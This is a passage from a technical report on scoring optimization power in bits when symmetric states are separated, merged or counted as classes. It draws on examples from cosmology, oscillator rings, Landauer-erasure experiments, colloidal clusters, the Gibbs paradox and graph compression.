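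The figure of 10 bits still depends on how one measures shape, as well as on the flow. The rectangle's area, ab, is constant because one side grows exactly as fast as the other shrinks. If we use ab instead of a as the measure of size, a small piece of the plane becomes d(ab) dr/(2r), which gives equal weight to equal ranges of log r. The flow shifts log r at a constant speed, so ratios that start between 1/2 and 1 end between 1/2048 and 1/1024. That range still spans one doubling, so the contraction is 0 bits, even though the attractor is the same under either measure.

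### Cosmological models without scale

Gryb uses the same mechanism to explain why so many processes run in only one direction in time even though the basic laws are very nearly reversible. By Gryb's criterion for redundant symmetry, the universe's overall size is redundant, but the Hubble parameter H, which is its relative rate of expansion, is not, because astronomers can measure H from the stretching of light.

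Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, point out that volume does not even appear in the equations of a standard model of a uniform universe filled with simple fields. The expansion acts on each field like friction. In the notation of Gryb's thesis, a field that changes at the rate v, with no forces on it, obeys

dv/dt = −3Hv

while volume grows at the relative rate 3H. The rate v is therefore inversely proportional to volume. Each doubling of the volume halves the range of possible values of v, which is 1 bit if all values in the original range were equally likely. In the full description, the growing range of volumes makes up for this, as the width did for the rectangles.

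Removing volume leaves an odd number of variables, since H no longer has a partner. In this smaller space, the natural volume of a set of states shrinks or grows at a rate proportional to a quantity Gryb calls the drag. The drag is one of the system's own variables, and it changes when time runs backward in a way that keeps Gryb and Friederich's laws reversible, even though they have attractors. Ordinary friction, by contrast, has a fixed coefficient and makes a law irreversible.

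Gryb assumes that space has no overall curvature, that the cosmological constant (which makes expansion accelerate) is positive, and that no observer measures a negative density of matter. Under these assumptions, H falls steadily toward a constant, and every solution approaches de Sitter space, an empty spacetime that expands exponentially. De Sitter space is an attractor of the description without scale.

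A second model consists of point particles that attract each other by gravity. Gryb removes their overall size and sets the total energy, momentum and angular momentum to zero. The drag grows in both directions of time away from a point of zero drag, and the particles collect into groups that fly apart. The attractors are therefore clumped states, while states near zero drag are typically smooth. A clumped state would score many more bits against a baseline taken near zero drag than against one taken near an attractor, because clumping would be more surprising under the first baseline. Gryb also has to impose a minimum distance between particles, because very close pairs would otherwise make some of the averages infinite.

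Gryb's definition of an attractor uses a measure only to ignore sets of measure zero, so the existence of these attractors does not depend on the exact choice of baseline, but their scores do. The standard measure on cosmological solutions is infinite because it adds up all possible volumes, so cosmologists cut the volume off at some maximum. Unlike the limits on the rectangles, this maximum cancels cleanly from the ratio of successes to possibilities, because the rest of the measure does not involve volume.

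The remaining measure depends on the value of H at which one applies it. Gryb reports a range of 85 orders of magnitude between the start of inflation, a proposed early burst of rapid expansion, and the present. That is a factor of about 2²⁸², so the choice of moment could change a score by as much as 282 bits. *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2020) describes the scale-free measures of known cosmological theories as badly asymmetric in time. This poses a difficulty for the usual explanation of time's direction, that the universe began in a very improbable state, because calling the state improbable requires a measure that does not change with time.

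Gryb acknowledges an objection to this approach. Given a conserved quantity, one can choose a description in which the drag is zero and the measure is constant, just as using ab removed the contraction of the rectangles. Gryb replies that a universe governed by general relativity has no simple conserved quantities of this kind, so such a measure would be extremely cumbersome to construct. That seems a good reason to prefer other measures in practice, but it does not single one out, and Gryb leaves finding a unique measure as an open problem. Anyone claiming that the universe has achieved a certain number of bits of optimization by approaching its attractor would therefore have to specify both the measure and the time.

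### Rings of oscillators

Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proves a law for the basins of a system that has both a continuous and a finite symmetry. The system is a ring of n identical oscillators. Each oscillator has a phase, which is an angle that shows how far it is through its cycle. It adjusts its phase according to how far ahead or behind its two neighbors are. The adjustment reverses when the difference in phase reverses, and it gets stronger as the difference grows, up to half a cycle.

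The ring settles into a "twisted state", in which the phase advances by the same amount from each oscillator to the next. The winding number q is the number of full turns the phase makes around the ring. When q = 0, all the oscillators are in step. Positive and negative q are twists in opposite directions, and every twisted state with |q| below n/2 is stable.

Almost every starting state has a winding number, found by adding the phase differences around the ring, each taken as less than half a cycle in either direction. The winding number could change only if one of these differences passed half a cycle. Groisman proves that this cannot happen, because a difference that reached half a cycle would be pulled back unless all the others were also at half a cycle, and the ring cannot reach that state in finite time. The basin of each twisted state is therefore the set of starting states with the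 same winding number as that state, apart from a set of probability zero.

This turns the size of a basin into a question about random sums. If all starting phases are equally likely, n − 1 of the differences are independent and uniform, and the last one is whatever closes the ring. Measured in cycles, each difference has variance 1/12, so for large n their sum is close to a bell curve with variance n/12. Rounding the sum to the nearest whole number gives q, and hence the share of starts that reach it:

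share of starts ≈ √(6/(πn)) × e^(−6q²/n)

The approximation holds for winding numbers up to any fixed multiple of √n, which covers nearly all random starts. For a ring of 100 oscillators, it gives the following scores for the choice of basin.

| Winding number | Share of starts | Bits for this twist | Bits if the mirror image also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.02 | 4.02 |
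| 10 | 0.034% | 11.51 | 10.51 |

Reversing the order of the oscillators changes q to −q. The formula contains q only as q², so mirror-image twists have equally large basins, and merging them removes exactly 1 bit. The state with q = 0 is its own mirror image, so its bit count doesn't change. Treating all 99 stable twists as equally likely would give each 6.63 bits, far too many for q = 0 and too few for q = 10.

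The continuous symmetry is the common phase shift, which adds the same angle to every phase. This leaves the differences between phases unchanged, so each twisted state is a circle of states. Groisman removes this freedom by requiring the phases to add up to zero. Unlike the circles on the disc, the orbits of this shift all have the same length, so removing them does not change any basin's share of the starting points.

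The common phase does affect how the score grows with precision. If the target specifies all 100 phases to within some tolerance, halving the tolerance adds 100 bits. If any common shift is acceptable, it adds 99. The ring itself does not supply the extra bit, because the sum of the phases never changes as it runs, and a disturbance that shifts them all together is permanent. The ring does not choose the winding number either. Both come from the start, but merging the common shifts removes more bits as the tolerance shrinks, while merging the mirror images always removes one. (Moving every oscillator's phase to its neighbor is also a symmetry, but for a twisted state this amounts to a common shift, so it adds no further copies.)

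No symmetry of the ring turns q = 0 into q = 5, and their basins differ in size by a factor of 4.5, but researchers may still have a reason to add the basins together. *Deeper but smaller* (2023), a study of oscillators that also interact in threes, measures how much of the state space each type of behavior takes up, so it reports one basin size for all twisted states combined. This merged target is much broader than an orbit. In Groisman's ring, it would score 0 bits, since almost every start leads to some twisted state.

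Groisman's results also show that the distance from an attractor to the edge of its basin is a poor guide to the basin's size. The smallest disturbance that can push the ring from the attractor out of its basin has size (π/√2)(1 − 2|q|/n). For 100 oscillators, this falls by 20%, from 2.22 at q = 0 to 1.78 at q = 10, while the basin's share of starting states falls by a factor of about 400. Nearly all of a basin's volume lies far from its attractor, in long "tentacles" that wind between the other basins.

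This explains an earlier disagreement. In 2006, Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan sampled the whole state space and conjectured that basin size falls off as e^(−kq²), for some constant k. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later estimated the distance from each twisted state to the edge of its basin and got e^(−k|q|). Zhang and Strogatz's *Basins with tentacles* (2021) supported the e^(−kq²) law and found that local estimates like theirs miss nearly all of a basin's volume. Scoring the choice of basin from small disturbances alone would repeat the mistake, unless small disturbances are the intended baseline.

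All these earlier studies used a sine function for the coupling, which weakens once two neighbors are more than a quarter of a cycle apart. Groisman's proof does not cover sine coupling, where the winding number can change early in a run and only twists with |q| below n/4 are stable. Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025), in *The size of the sync basin resolved*, argue that the bell-curve law still holds because the winding number settles before distant oscillators can influence one another. In simulations with up to 1,280 oscillators, the settling time grew only with the logarithm of the ring's size. Their argument is partly numerical, and the constant in the exponent depends on a variance measured after the early changes, so the bits in the table apply to the 2026 model but may not apply to the sine version.

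## Physical and coding evidence on the bits that separate symmetric states

In some systems, the bits that distinguish symmetric copies have measurable effects. They can show up as heat when someone resets a memory, as a difference in how often two shapes form, or as extra length in a compressed file. The researchers below were not studying optimization power, so the conversions of their results into scores are this report's own.

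### Resetting a one-bit memory

A bead that can rest in either of two equal wells stores one bit. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that resetting such a memory to a chosen state, whatever state it was in before, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the reset, both wells are equally likely, and afterwards only one is possible, so the memory loses one bit of entropy and its surroundings must gain at least as much.

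Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested the limit with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimeter wide, suspended in water. A laser switching between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells. With the barrier above 8 kT, the bead typically stayed in one well for about 3,000 seconds. To reset it, the researchers lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, pushed the bead toward the chosen well with a steadily growing force, then removed the force and restored the barrier. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles, including starts from both wells. As they made the push slower, the average heat fell toward kT ln 2 and leveled off there.

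About 5% of the resets failed even with a strong push, which matters because an unreliable reset has a lower limit. For a success rate r, the minimum heat is

kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

This is kT ln 2 multiplied by the selection term for two attractors, 1 − H(p). It falls to zero at r = 0.5, when the bead is equally likely to end up in either well. At r = 0.95, it is 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT at r = 1.

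In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) averaged the heat only over runs that ended in the right well and treated the result as an approximation to a perfect reset. They extrapolated to infinitely slow resets and got 0.72 kT. The approximation is poor when failures are common. At one setting with 80% success, the average heat released was 0.59 kT for successful runs and 0.26 kT for all runs, compared with a minimum of 0.19 kT for that success rate. They also left out some of the heat, which they estimated by simulation. They give the omitted amount both as 0.7 kT and as 10% of the limit, which would be 0.07 kT, and only the smaller figure is compatible with their conclusion.

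Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided most of these problems and compared the two procedures most relevant here. A camera located a fluorescent particle every hundredth of a second, and electrodes then applied the force that a double well would have exerted at that point. The barrier between the wells was 13 kT high, so the particle almost never crossed it by accident. In the first procedure, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells so that the particle always ended up on the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. In the second, they moved the barrier in the same way but without the tilt, and the particle ended up on either side at random.

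For infinitely slow cycles, the tilted procedure needed 0.71 kT of work and the untilted one 0.05 kT, each with an uncertainty of 0.03 kT. The difference of 0.66 kT corresponds to 0.95 bits, which agrees with one bit within the measurement error. Reaching a named well therefore takes one more bit's worth of work than reaching "either well", which matches the one-bit difference between the separate and merged counts.

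The agreement holds for the procedure as a whole but not for every run. Some of the tilted runs needed less than kT ln 2, and a few drew energy from the water.

Someone who knows that the bead is on the left can, in principle, move it to the right with as little work as they like by moving it slowly. The result still scores one bit against an even baseline. Bérut and colleagues knew where their bead started, but their procedure did not use that knowledge, so the same push had to succeed from either well. The minimum work requirement comes from bringing two possible starting states to one end state, which is contraction in the sense used for Flint's program.

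One also cannot infer a device's bits of optimization from its energy use. Jun and colleagues put the energy of an elementary switching operation in electronics at about 1,000 kT, more than a thousand times the minimum for one bit.

The work needed to erase a bit changes if the wells are not copies of each other. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasing a bit could take less than kT ln 2. If an undisturbed bead spends three quarters of its time in the wider well, a slow reset into that well needs at least log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits' worth of work, or 0.29 kT, while a reset into the narrower one needs at least 2 bits' worth, or 1.39 kT. Unequal wells fail the baseline condition, so subtracting one bit would be wrong in both cases.

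### Leaving the well to chance

When chance puts a bead in one of two wells, the bead's range shrinks without anyone doing work to select a well. Roldán, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Universal features in the energetics of symmetry breaking*, measured the effects on energy and entropy. They held a plastic bead in two overlapping laser traps and moved one trap away until the single well became two. The bead sometimes moved with that trap and sometimes stayed with the other, and a voltage across the water could make either outcome more likely. They repeated the cycle for at least 40 minutes at each setting, completing 480 fast cycles or 200 slow ones.

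Their theory covers each outcome separately. If the bead ends up in a trap it enters with probability p, the average entropy production is at least k ln p, which is negative. Bead and water together can therefore lose up to log₂(1/p) bits of entropy, the same number of bits that reaching the trap would count for if it were the target. This is 1 bit for an even split and 2.32 bits for an outcome with probability 0.2. Moving the traps back together produces at least −k ln p̃ of entropy, where p̃ is the probability that the same movement in reverse would put the bead in that trap. The measurements agreed with both bounds, except for the entropy loss in the least likely outcomes, for which the researchers had little data.

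The loss doesn't violate the second law, because it exists only for someone who knows which trap holds the bead. Its average over the outcomes is at most H(p), the uncertainty of someone who has not looked.

Someone who has looked can extract work. Roldán and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the Szilard engine, a thought experiment from 1929 in which knowing where a single molecule is allows someone to turn heat into work. They separated the traps at a voltage that gave the two outcomes probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. After checking where the bead was, they changed the voltage to favor that trap, with reverse probabilities of 0.93 and 0.99, and moved the traps back together. By their formula, the most work such a cycle could yield is

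kT [0.35 ln(0.93/0.35) + 0.65 ln(0.99/0.65)] = 0.62 kT

compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect engine with an even split. The measured entropy production was negative on average, as the formula allows, although the researchers did not carry out the final step of returning the voltage to its starting value. If they had used the same voltage whatever the outcome, the formula would have ruled out any gain.

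So someone who knows which of two symmetric wells a system is in can extract up to kT ln 2 of work, and resetting the system without knowing this takes at least as much work. A target that merges the two wells leaves out the bit that separates them. This is harmless if nobody will use the bit, but for the engine, that bit is the part of the state that makes the work possible.

The entropy of a system can fall or rise when its symmetry breaks. *On Entropic Characterization of Symmetry Breaking in Dynamical Systems I* (2025) finds no universal rule for the change, which depends on how narrow each symmetric copy is and how many copies there are. For example, suppose a uniform distribution splits into two non-overlapping patches, each a quarter as wide as the original. The narrowing removes 2 bits and the choice of patch adds 1, so the entropy falls by 1 bit. With eight such patches, it would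 rise by 1 bit.

### Clusters of six spheres

Meng, Arkus and colleagues (2010), in *The Free-Energy Landscape of Clusters of Attractive Hard Spheres*, let plastic spheres a thousandth of a millimeter wide stick together in thousands of tiny water-filled wells. Much smaller gel particles in the water pushed the spheres together, so each contact between spheres lowered the energy by about 4 kT. Six spheres can form two rigid shapes: an octahedron, and a polytetrahedron made of three tetrahedra joined face to face. Both have 12 contacts and therefore the same energy. The clusters changed from one shape to the other over minutes, which indicates that they had reached equilibrium.

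The polytetrahedron turned up about 22 times as often as the octahedron. Most of the difference comes from the symmetry number, which is 24 for an octahedron and 2 for a polytetrahedron. Rovnyak and Rovnyak (2026), in *Viewpoint*, define this as the number of identical configurations that rotation can produce. The ratios and bits below come from Meng and colleagues' figures.

| Quantity | Octahedron | Polytetrahedron | Factor favoring polytetrahedron | Bits |
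|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry number | 24 | 2 | 12 | 3.58 |
| Moment of inertia (square root) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| Vibration | 0.034 | 0.061 | 1.79 | 0.84 |
| Predicted share | 4.0% | 96.0% | 24 | 4.58 |
| Observed share | 4.3% | 95.7% | 22.3 | 4.48 |

The first three contributions add up to 4.62 bits instead of 4.58 because the published values are rounded. Symmetry accounts for 3.58 bits, more than three quarters of the total. The rest comes from the polytetrahedron's greater spread and the extra room its spheres have to vibrate.

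The symmetry number determines how many ways each shape can be assembled. Spheres numbered 1 to 6 can be assigned to the positions in a shape in 6! = 720 ways. For the octahedron, rotation makes these assignments equivalent in groups of 24, leaving 720/24 = 30 different labeled clusters. For the polytetrahedron, the groups have 2 assignments each, leaving 720/2 = 360. In the earlier vocabulary, relabeling is the symmetry, each shape is an orbit, and the symmetry number is the size of the stabilizer.

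This gives a physical test of the class count. Treating the two shapes as equally likely predicts 50% octahedra, or 1 bit for making one. The merged count, which treats all 390 labeled clusters as equally likely, predicts 30/390 = 7.7%, or 3.70 bits. The observed share is 4.3%, or 4.54 bits, which is much closer to the merged count. The remaining 0.84-bit difference arises because the labeled clusters are not quite equally likely. The experiment measures how common each shape is at equilibrium, so it supports the merged count only if equilibrium is the baseline.

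If the target is a particular labeled cluster, with every numbered sphere in its assigned place, the octahedron scores 4.54 + log₂ 30 = 9.45 bits and the polytetrahedron 0.06 + log₂ 360 = 8.56 bits. Most of the difference between the shapes disappears because it came from the number of labelings. The remaining 0.89 bits come from spread and vibration, and from the small gap between the predicted and observed shares.

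*Physical interpretation of the partition function for colloidal clusters* (Klein, Perry and Manoharan, 2018) explains how a process with no information about symmetry produces the factor of 12. Breaking any of the octahedron's 12 contacts lets it turn into a polytetrahedron, but only one of the polytetrahedron's 12 contacts allows the reverse change when broken. At equilibrium, the changes in each direction have to balance, so if all contacts break equally often, there must be 12 polytetrahedra for every octahedron.

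Symmetry has a similar effect on other small clusters. With eight spheres, 16 shapes are possible, and Meng and colleagues never saw the three with the highest symmetry numbers. In larger clusters, other effects can outweigh symmetry. With ten spheres, only three of the 393 possible shapes have an extra contact, but they made up about 10% of the clusters. *Free energy of singular sticky-sphere clusters* (2016) covers clusters of up to 19 spheres and finds that shapes with the most extra contacts dominate in the larger clusters. A baseline that accounts only for symmetry would be badly wrong for these larger clusters.

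### Why labeled and unlabeled spheres give the same answer

The spheres are large enough that a researcher could, in principle, tell them apart. Meng and colleagues chose not to, and used the same symmetry numbers they would have used for identical molecules. In *Symmetry Numbers for Rigid, Flexible and Fluxional Molecules*, Gilson and Irikura (2010) examine why such calculations need a symmetry number. Klein and colleagues report that Gilson and Irikura concluded the symmetry number is a mathematical artifact of how one chooses the region of states to count.

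The six spheres show why either choice works. Let R be the volume of all possible orientations of a labeled cluster.

| Method | Octahedron | Polytetrahedron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every labeling in every orientation | 30R | 360R | 12 |
| Ignore labels and count each distinguishable orientation once | R/24 | R/2 | 12 |

Going from one row to the other divides both totals by 720, which cancels in the ratio, so the score for making an octahedron is the same under both methods. An error arises only when someone mixes the two methods. In an example from Klein and colleagues, someone counts a single orientation and ignores labels, but forgets that an octahedron can reach this orientation in 24 ways and a polytetrahedron in only two. This overcounts octahedra by a factor of 12, or 3.58 bits.

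Optimization scores can have the same kind of error. Dropping labels from the target but not from the state space would divide the target's size by up to n! and raise the score by up to log₂ n! bits that don't come from optimization.

### The Gibbs paradox

The factor that cancels for the clusters doesn't always cancel when particles can move between containers. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with 50 molecules of the same gas on each side. Removing the partition doubles the space available to every molecule, so the entropy rises by 100 bits if we count labeled positions. Putting the partition back seems to restore the original state, which would undo the increase, but the entropy should not fall. This is called the Gibbs paradox.

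The usual solution is to divide the number of arrangements of N identical particles by N!, the number of ways to relabel them. For 100 particles, this removes log₂ 100! = 525 bits. With the partition in place, each side has its own factor of 50!, which removes 2 × 214.2 = 428.4 bits. The increase in entropy is now

100 − (524.8 − 428.4) = 3.65 bits

The remaining 3.65 bits arise because the open box also allows uneven splits, such as 48 molecules on one side and 52 on the other. An exact 50–50 split has a probability of about 8%, as with 100 coins. This remainder grows very slowly with the number of molecules. For 10²⁰ molecules, it is about 34 bits, compared with 10²⁰ bits for the labeled count.

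Returning all 100 molecules to their original sides scores 100 bits of optimization, while getting any 50 molecules onto each side scores 3.65 bits. If the two sides originally held different gases, the 100-bit score applies, because only exchanges within each gas are symmetries. Separating the mixture then takes at least 100 kT ln 2 of work, and this minimum is the same however slightly the gases differ.

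In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that the right entropy depends on which differences an experimenter can control. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart until someone discovers a material that dissolves only one of them. Before the discovery, mixing them has no usable effect, and an entropy that treats them as one gas predicts every experiment correctly. Afterward, someone can use the material as a filter and get work from the mixing. The later experiments need a different entropy because experimenters can now do more with the same gases.

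A common opposing view is that identical quantum particles cannot be told apart even in principle. Exchanging two of them does not produce a new physical state, so the factor N! is a fact about the particles and does not depend on what anyone can do. On this view, the two kinds of argon were always different, and the earlier calculation overlooked this. Jaynes could reply that the earlier calculation still gave correct predictions for everything anyone could do at the time.

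Klein and colleagues derive the correct symmetry numbers from classical physics for spheres that each contain a different number of molecules, which counts against the claim that such factors must come from quantum mechanics. But their result does not show that researchers can always choose between separate and merged counts. A researcher could dye the spheres and decide to track them. Helium atoms of the same isotope in the same internal state cannot be labeled this way, and the quantum account of two such atoms has only one state to count. Jaynes's argument therefore fits cases in which the copies are physically different, which are also the cases in which this choice arises.

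### Networks without names

The same 525 bits appear in data compression. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by links (edges). Swapping the names of two vertices usually produces a different labeled graph, but all the relabeled versions share one structure, the pattern of links.

Choi and Szpankowski (2012) calculated how many bits this saves. Their formula follows from counting orbits:

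1. A graph with n vertices has n! possible assignments of names.
2. Some of these leave every link in place. They are the graph's automorphisms, and they form its stabilizer.
3. A structure therefore has n! / (number of automorphisms) different labeled versions.
4. If all of them are equally likely, specifying one takes log₂ n! − log₂ (number of automorphisms) bits.
5. The entropy of a labeled graph is the entropy of its structure plus the average number of bits in step 4.

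Rearranging gives

entropy of structure = entropy of labeled graph − log₂ n! + mean log₂ (number of automorphisms)

The smallest interesting case has three vertices, with a separate coin toss for each of the three possible edges. This is the three-coin example with edges in place of heads. A labeled graph takes 3 bits. The empty graph and the triangle have six automorphisms each, and the other two structures have two each, so the mean base-2 logarithm of the number of automorphisms is 0.25 × 2.585 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.396. The structure's entropy is 3 − 2.585 + 1.396 = 1.81 bits, which is also the average merged score for three coins.

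With 100 vertices, there are 4,950 possible edges, and nearly every random graph has no automorphism except the one that leaves every label in place. The structure of a random graph therefore has an entropy of about 4,950 − 525 = 4,425 bits. The same subtraction applies to optimization scores, so building one particular labeled graph without symmetry scores 4,950 bits, while building any graph with the same structure scores about 4,425.

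As a random graph grows, the saving from leaving out vertex names becomes a smaller part of the total. *Graph Compression with Side Information at the Decoder* (2023) notes that, for n vertices, the saving is roughly n log n bits out of a total that grows like n². With 1,000 vertices, it is 8,529 bits out of 499,500, or 1.7%. In other networks, the names account for nearly all the information. *Rooting Out Entropy* (2026) describes a model that starts from a small fixed graph and adds vertices by copying the links of existing ones. Copies of the same vertex are interchangeable, so the structure depends only on how many copies each original has. With six original vertices and a million in total, the published formulas give about 2.1 million bits for the labeled graph and about 100 for the structure.

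The formula requires every relabeling to be equally likely, which is again the baseline condition. *Compression and Symmetry of Small-World Graphs and Structures* (2020) covers the more general case where only some relabelings of a graph have positive probability. In that case, the number of these relabelings replaces n!.

Some relabelings may also erase information that matters. *Structural Entropy of the Stochastic Block Models* (2021) studies networks divided into communities and defines an entropy that preserves the division. Suppose 100 people belong to two communities of 50, and only exchanges within a community count as symmetries. For a network with no automorphisms, the saving is then log₂ (50! × 50!) = 428 bits instead of 525. The other 96 bits specify who belongs to which community. The calculation uses the same factorials as the one for the two gases, and it also depends on whether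 the difference between the two kinds matters.

### Recovering the bits in practice

A file format has to put the vertices in some order, even if the order means nothing. Bits-back coding uses this freedom to carry other data. Suppose someone sends two different numbers whose order doesn't matter. They can send the smaller number first to indicate a 0 and the larger first to indicate a 1. The receiver gets both numbers and one extra bit. A set of 100 different numbers can carry about 525 extra bits in the same way, which offsets some of the bits needed to send the numbers.

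*Entropy Coding of Unordered Data Structures* (2024) extends this idea to unordered data in general, including graphs. It introduces shuffle coding, the first general method to reach the theoretical limit for sequences of such objects, and tests it on molecules and social networks. *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) applies bits-back methods to similarity search systems, where the order of item IDs in a list often doesn't matter.

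The sender needs other data to encode in the order of the first object. This initial overhead matters little over a long sequence but can cancel much of the saving for a single object. The compressed file may also be less convenient to use. According to *Rooting Out Entropy*, optimal compression methods exist for both the labeled and unlabeled versions of the copying model, but neither method is known to allow fast lookups in the compressed file.

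The saving also depends on nobody needing the names. The numbers that a file assigns to the atoms in a molecule usually mean nothing to a chemist, but the vertices in a social network are people. Someone who receives only the structure can work out how many friends a typical member has, but not who those friends are. If the network has 100 members and no symmetry, matching a list of their names to the vertices takes 525 bits.

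## Choosing and reporting a convention

Whether the 525 bits for matching names to vertices belong in a score depends on what someone wants to know. But whatever the purpose, a score in bits should meet four requirements:

- Chance: the score is −log₂ of the probability that the baseline alone would hit the target.
- Labels: adding labels that nobody uses does not change the score.
- Coarsening: describing the outcome in less detail never raises the score.
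- Addition: when independent systems each hit a target of their own, their scores add up to the joint score.

Most of these requirements have precedents. The chance requirement is already in *Measuring Optimization Power*. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommends what turns out to be Yudkowsky's measure, partly because splitting or merging states doesn't affect it. *Optimisation Measures* suggests addition as a topic for later work, since the information in independent events adds up. The results of testing the three counts against all four requirements are derived here, not taken from published work.

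### Two machines and eight cells

Suppose two identical machines each place a counter in one of eight cells. If nobody aims the machines, each counter lands in a random cell, independently of the other, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 equally likely placements. The only symmetry is exchanging the machines. This leaves the eight placements with both counters in the same cell unchanged and pairs up the other 56, giving 8 + 28 = 36 classes.

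| Result | Separate | Merged | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both counters in cell 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.17 |
| One in cell 1, one in cell 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.17 |
| Counters in different cells | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

One machine that puts its counter in a chosen cell scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so two such machines should score 6. The merged count gives 6 bits when both counters go to cell 1, but 5 bits when one goes to cell 1 and the other to cell 2, because either order counts as success. The missing bit is the choice of which machine goes where, which doesn't exist when both counters go to the same cell. The 5-bit score doesn't violate the addition requirement, because neither machine has its own target when either order counts.

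The class count gives 5.17 bits even when both counters go to cell 1, so it violates the requirement. The shortfall grows with the number of machines. If 100 machines all choose cell 1, the merged score is 300 bits, but the class score is only 34.6 bits because there are about 26 billion ways to distribute 100 indistinguishable counters among eight cells. Another machine choosing cell 1 would add 3 bits to the merged score but only 0.1 to the class score.

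Counting by class can also violate the coarsening requirement. The counters land in different cells in 56 of the 64 placements, so this outcome scores 0.19 bits. Ignoring which machine placed which counter discards information but raises the class score to 0.36 bits, because 28 of the 36 classes qualify. The eight queens puzzle had a smaller rise, from 8.776 to 8.782 bits. The merged score cannot rise this way, because a coarser description can add states to the target but cannot remove any, and every state keeps its baseline probability.

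The separate count fails the labels requirement. Diaconis and Howes show the 16 ways to join four numbered points into a tree (a network without loops) with point 1 as its root. Ignoring the other three numbers leaves four shapes. One is a chain that starts at the root, whose other points can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. If all 16 trees are equally likely, making this chain scores log₂ (16/6) = 1.42 bits, while making it with one particular numbering scores 4 bits. If nobody reads the numbers, the extra 2.58 bits are spurious. The merged count gives 1.42 bits with or without the numbers, as long as each shape keeps its probability, and the class count gives 2 bits either way.

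| Requirement | Separate | Merged | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | yes | yes | only if classes are equally likely |
| Labels | no | yes | yes |
| Coarsening | yes | yes | not always |
| Addition | yes | yes | not if a symmetry exchanges the systems |

### When the class count is a real chance

The class count assumes equally likely classes, so here it gives the correct probability for every class only if each has a probability of 1/36. The count can still be right for some targets by coincidence. For example, getting at least two heads in three coin tosses covers four of the eight sequences and two of the four classes, so it scores 1 bit by either count.

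In *Analysis of a Twisted Bose–Einstein Markov Chain*, Feng and Paguyo (2026) study a generalized Burnside process whose basic version makes the classes equally likely. With two counters and eight cells, each round moves the counters separately to random cells if they start in different cells. If they start in the same cell, they move together to a random cell half the time and separately otherwise.

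We can check the result by finding how often the counters share a cell in the long run. After a round in which they share one, they share one again with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1/8) = 9/16. After a round in which they don't, the probability is 1/8. The long-run share s therefore satisfies

s = (9/16)s + (1/8)(1 − s)

which gives s = 2/9, or 8/36. The eight classes with a shared cell are equally likely, so each has probability 1/36. The remaining 28/36 is divided equally among the 28 other classes, which also have 1/36 each. Any initial excess of shared cells shrinks to 7/16 of its size each round, as Feng and Paguyo's general formula predicts.

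A simpler process gives the same baseline. The first counter lands in a random cell, and the second is twice as likely to land in that cell as in any other, so they share a cell with probability 2/9. Putting both in cell 1 scores 3 bits for the first counter and log₂ (9/2) = 2.17 bits for the second, for a total of 5.17 bits. The class count fails the addition requirement for independent machines because under its baseline the machines tend to copy each other, so agreement scores fewer bits.

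Feng and Paguyo's process also has an adjustable parameter, θ. Counters that share a cell move together with probability 1/(θ + 1), so the version above has θ = 1. From their formula for the long-run probabilities, both counters in cell 1 score

log₂ [8(8θ + 1)/(θ + 1)]

This is 5.17 bits at θ = 1 and 5.50 at θ = 2, and approaches 6 as θ grows. The class and merged counts are therefore two settings of one family of baselines. Watching how often unaimed counters share a cell would show which setting fits the machines.

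Swapping two identical helium atoms doesn't produce a separate arrangement, so there are no copies to merge. Suppose two helium-4 atoms in the same internal state don't interact and have eight states of motion with equal energy available. All 36 arrangements are then equally likely at equilibrium, so putting both atoms in state 1 scores log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits.

### The case for each count

The separate count is right when it matters which counter is which. Suppose the counters are blood samples from two patients, and an analyzer reports the result from slot 1 as the first patient's. Swapping the samples would give each patient the other's diagnosis. Getting the samples into the correct slots is therefore worth 6 bits. Reporting 5 bits would mean counting the swapped arrangement as a success too.

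This count can also be justified when nobody announced a target in advance, if there are enough runs. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes that stating what a mind wants should shorten the total description of what happens, even when that description includes the statement. If the machines put their counters in cells 1 and 2 once, saying which machine used which cell takes 1 bit and saves 1 bit, for no gain. If they use the same order 20 times, saying so still takes 1 bit but saves 20, a gain of 19. In general, with k equally likely copies and n identical results, the gain is (n − 1) log₂ k bits. By the same rule, if the tile jams once at 17 degrees, naming that orientation afterwards takes 8.49 bits, which cancels the whole score.

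The best argument for the merged count is that it does not depend on how anyone lists the states. One observer might record 64 placements and another only 36 arrangements, but they get the same score if they agree on the probabilities and on what counts as success. This makes merged scores the easiest to compare between researchers. However, a machine that always picks the same copy gets the same merged score as one that picks a different copy each time.

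The class count measures the variety of distinguishable results. It needs no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows what the machines would do without aiming. A designer choosing from a catalog of 36 arrangements has to specify one of 36, and may not care that a machine that wasn't aiming would produce some of them twice as often as others. But unless the arrangements are equally likely, 5.17 bits measures only the size of the catalog, not how surprising the result was.

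### Tyler's objection to large spaces

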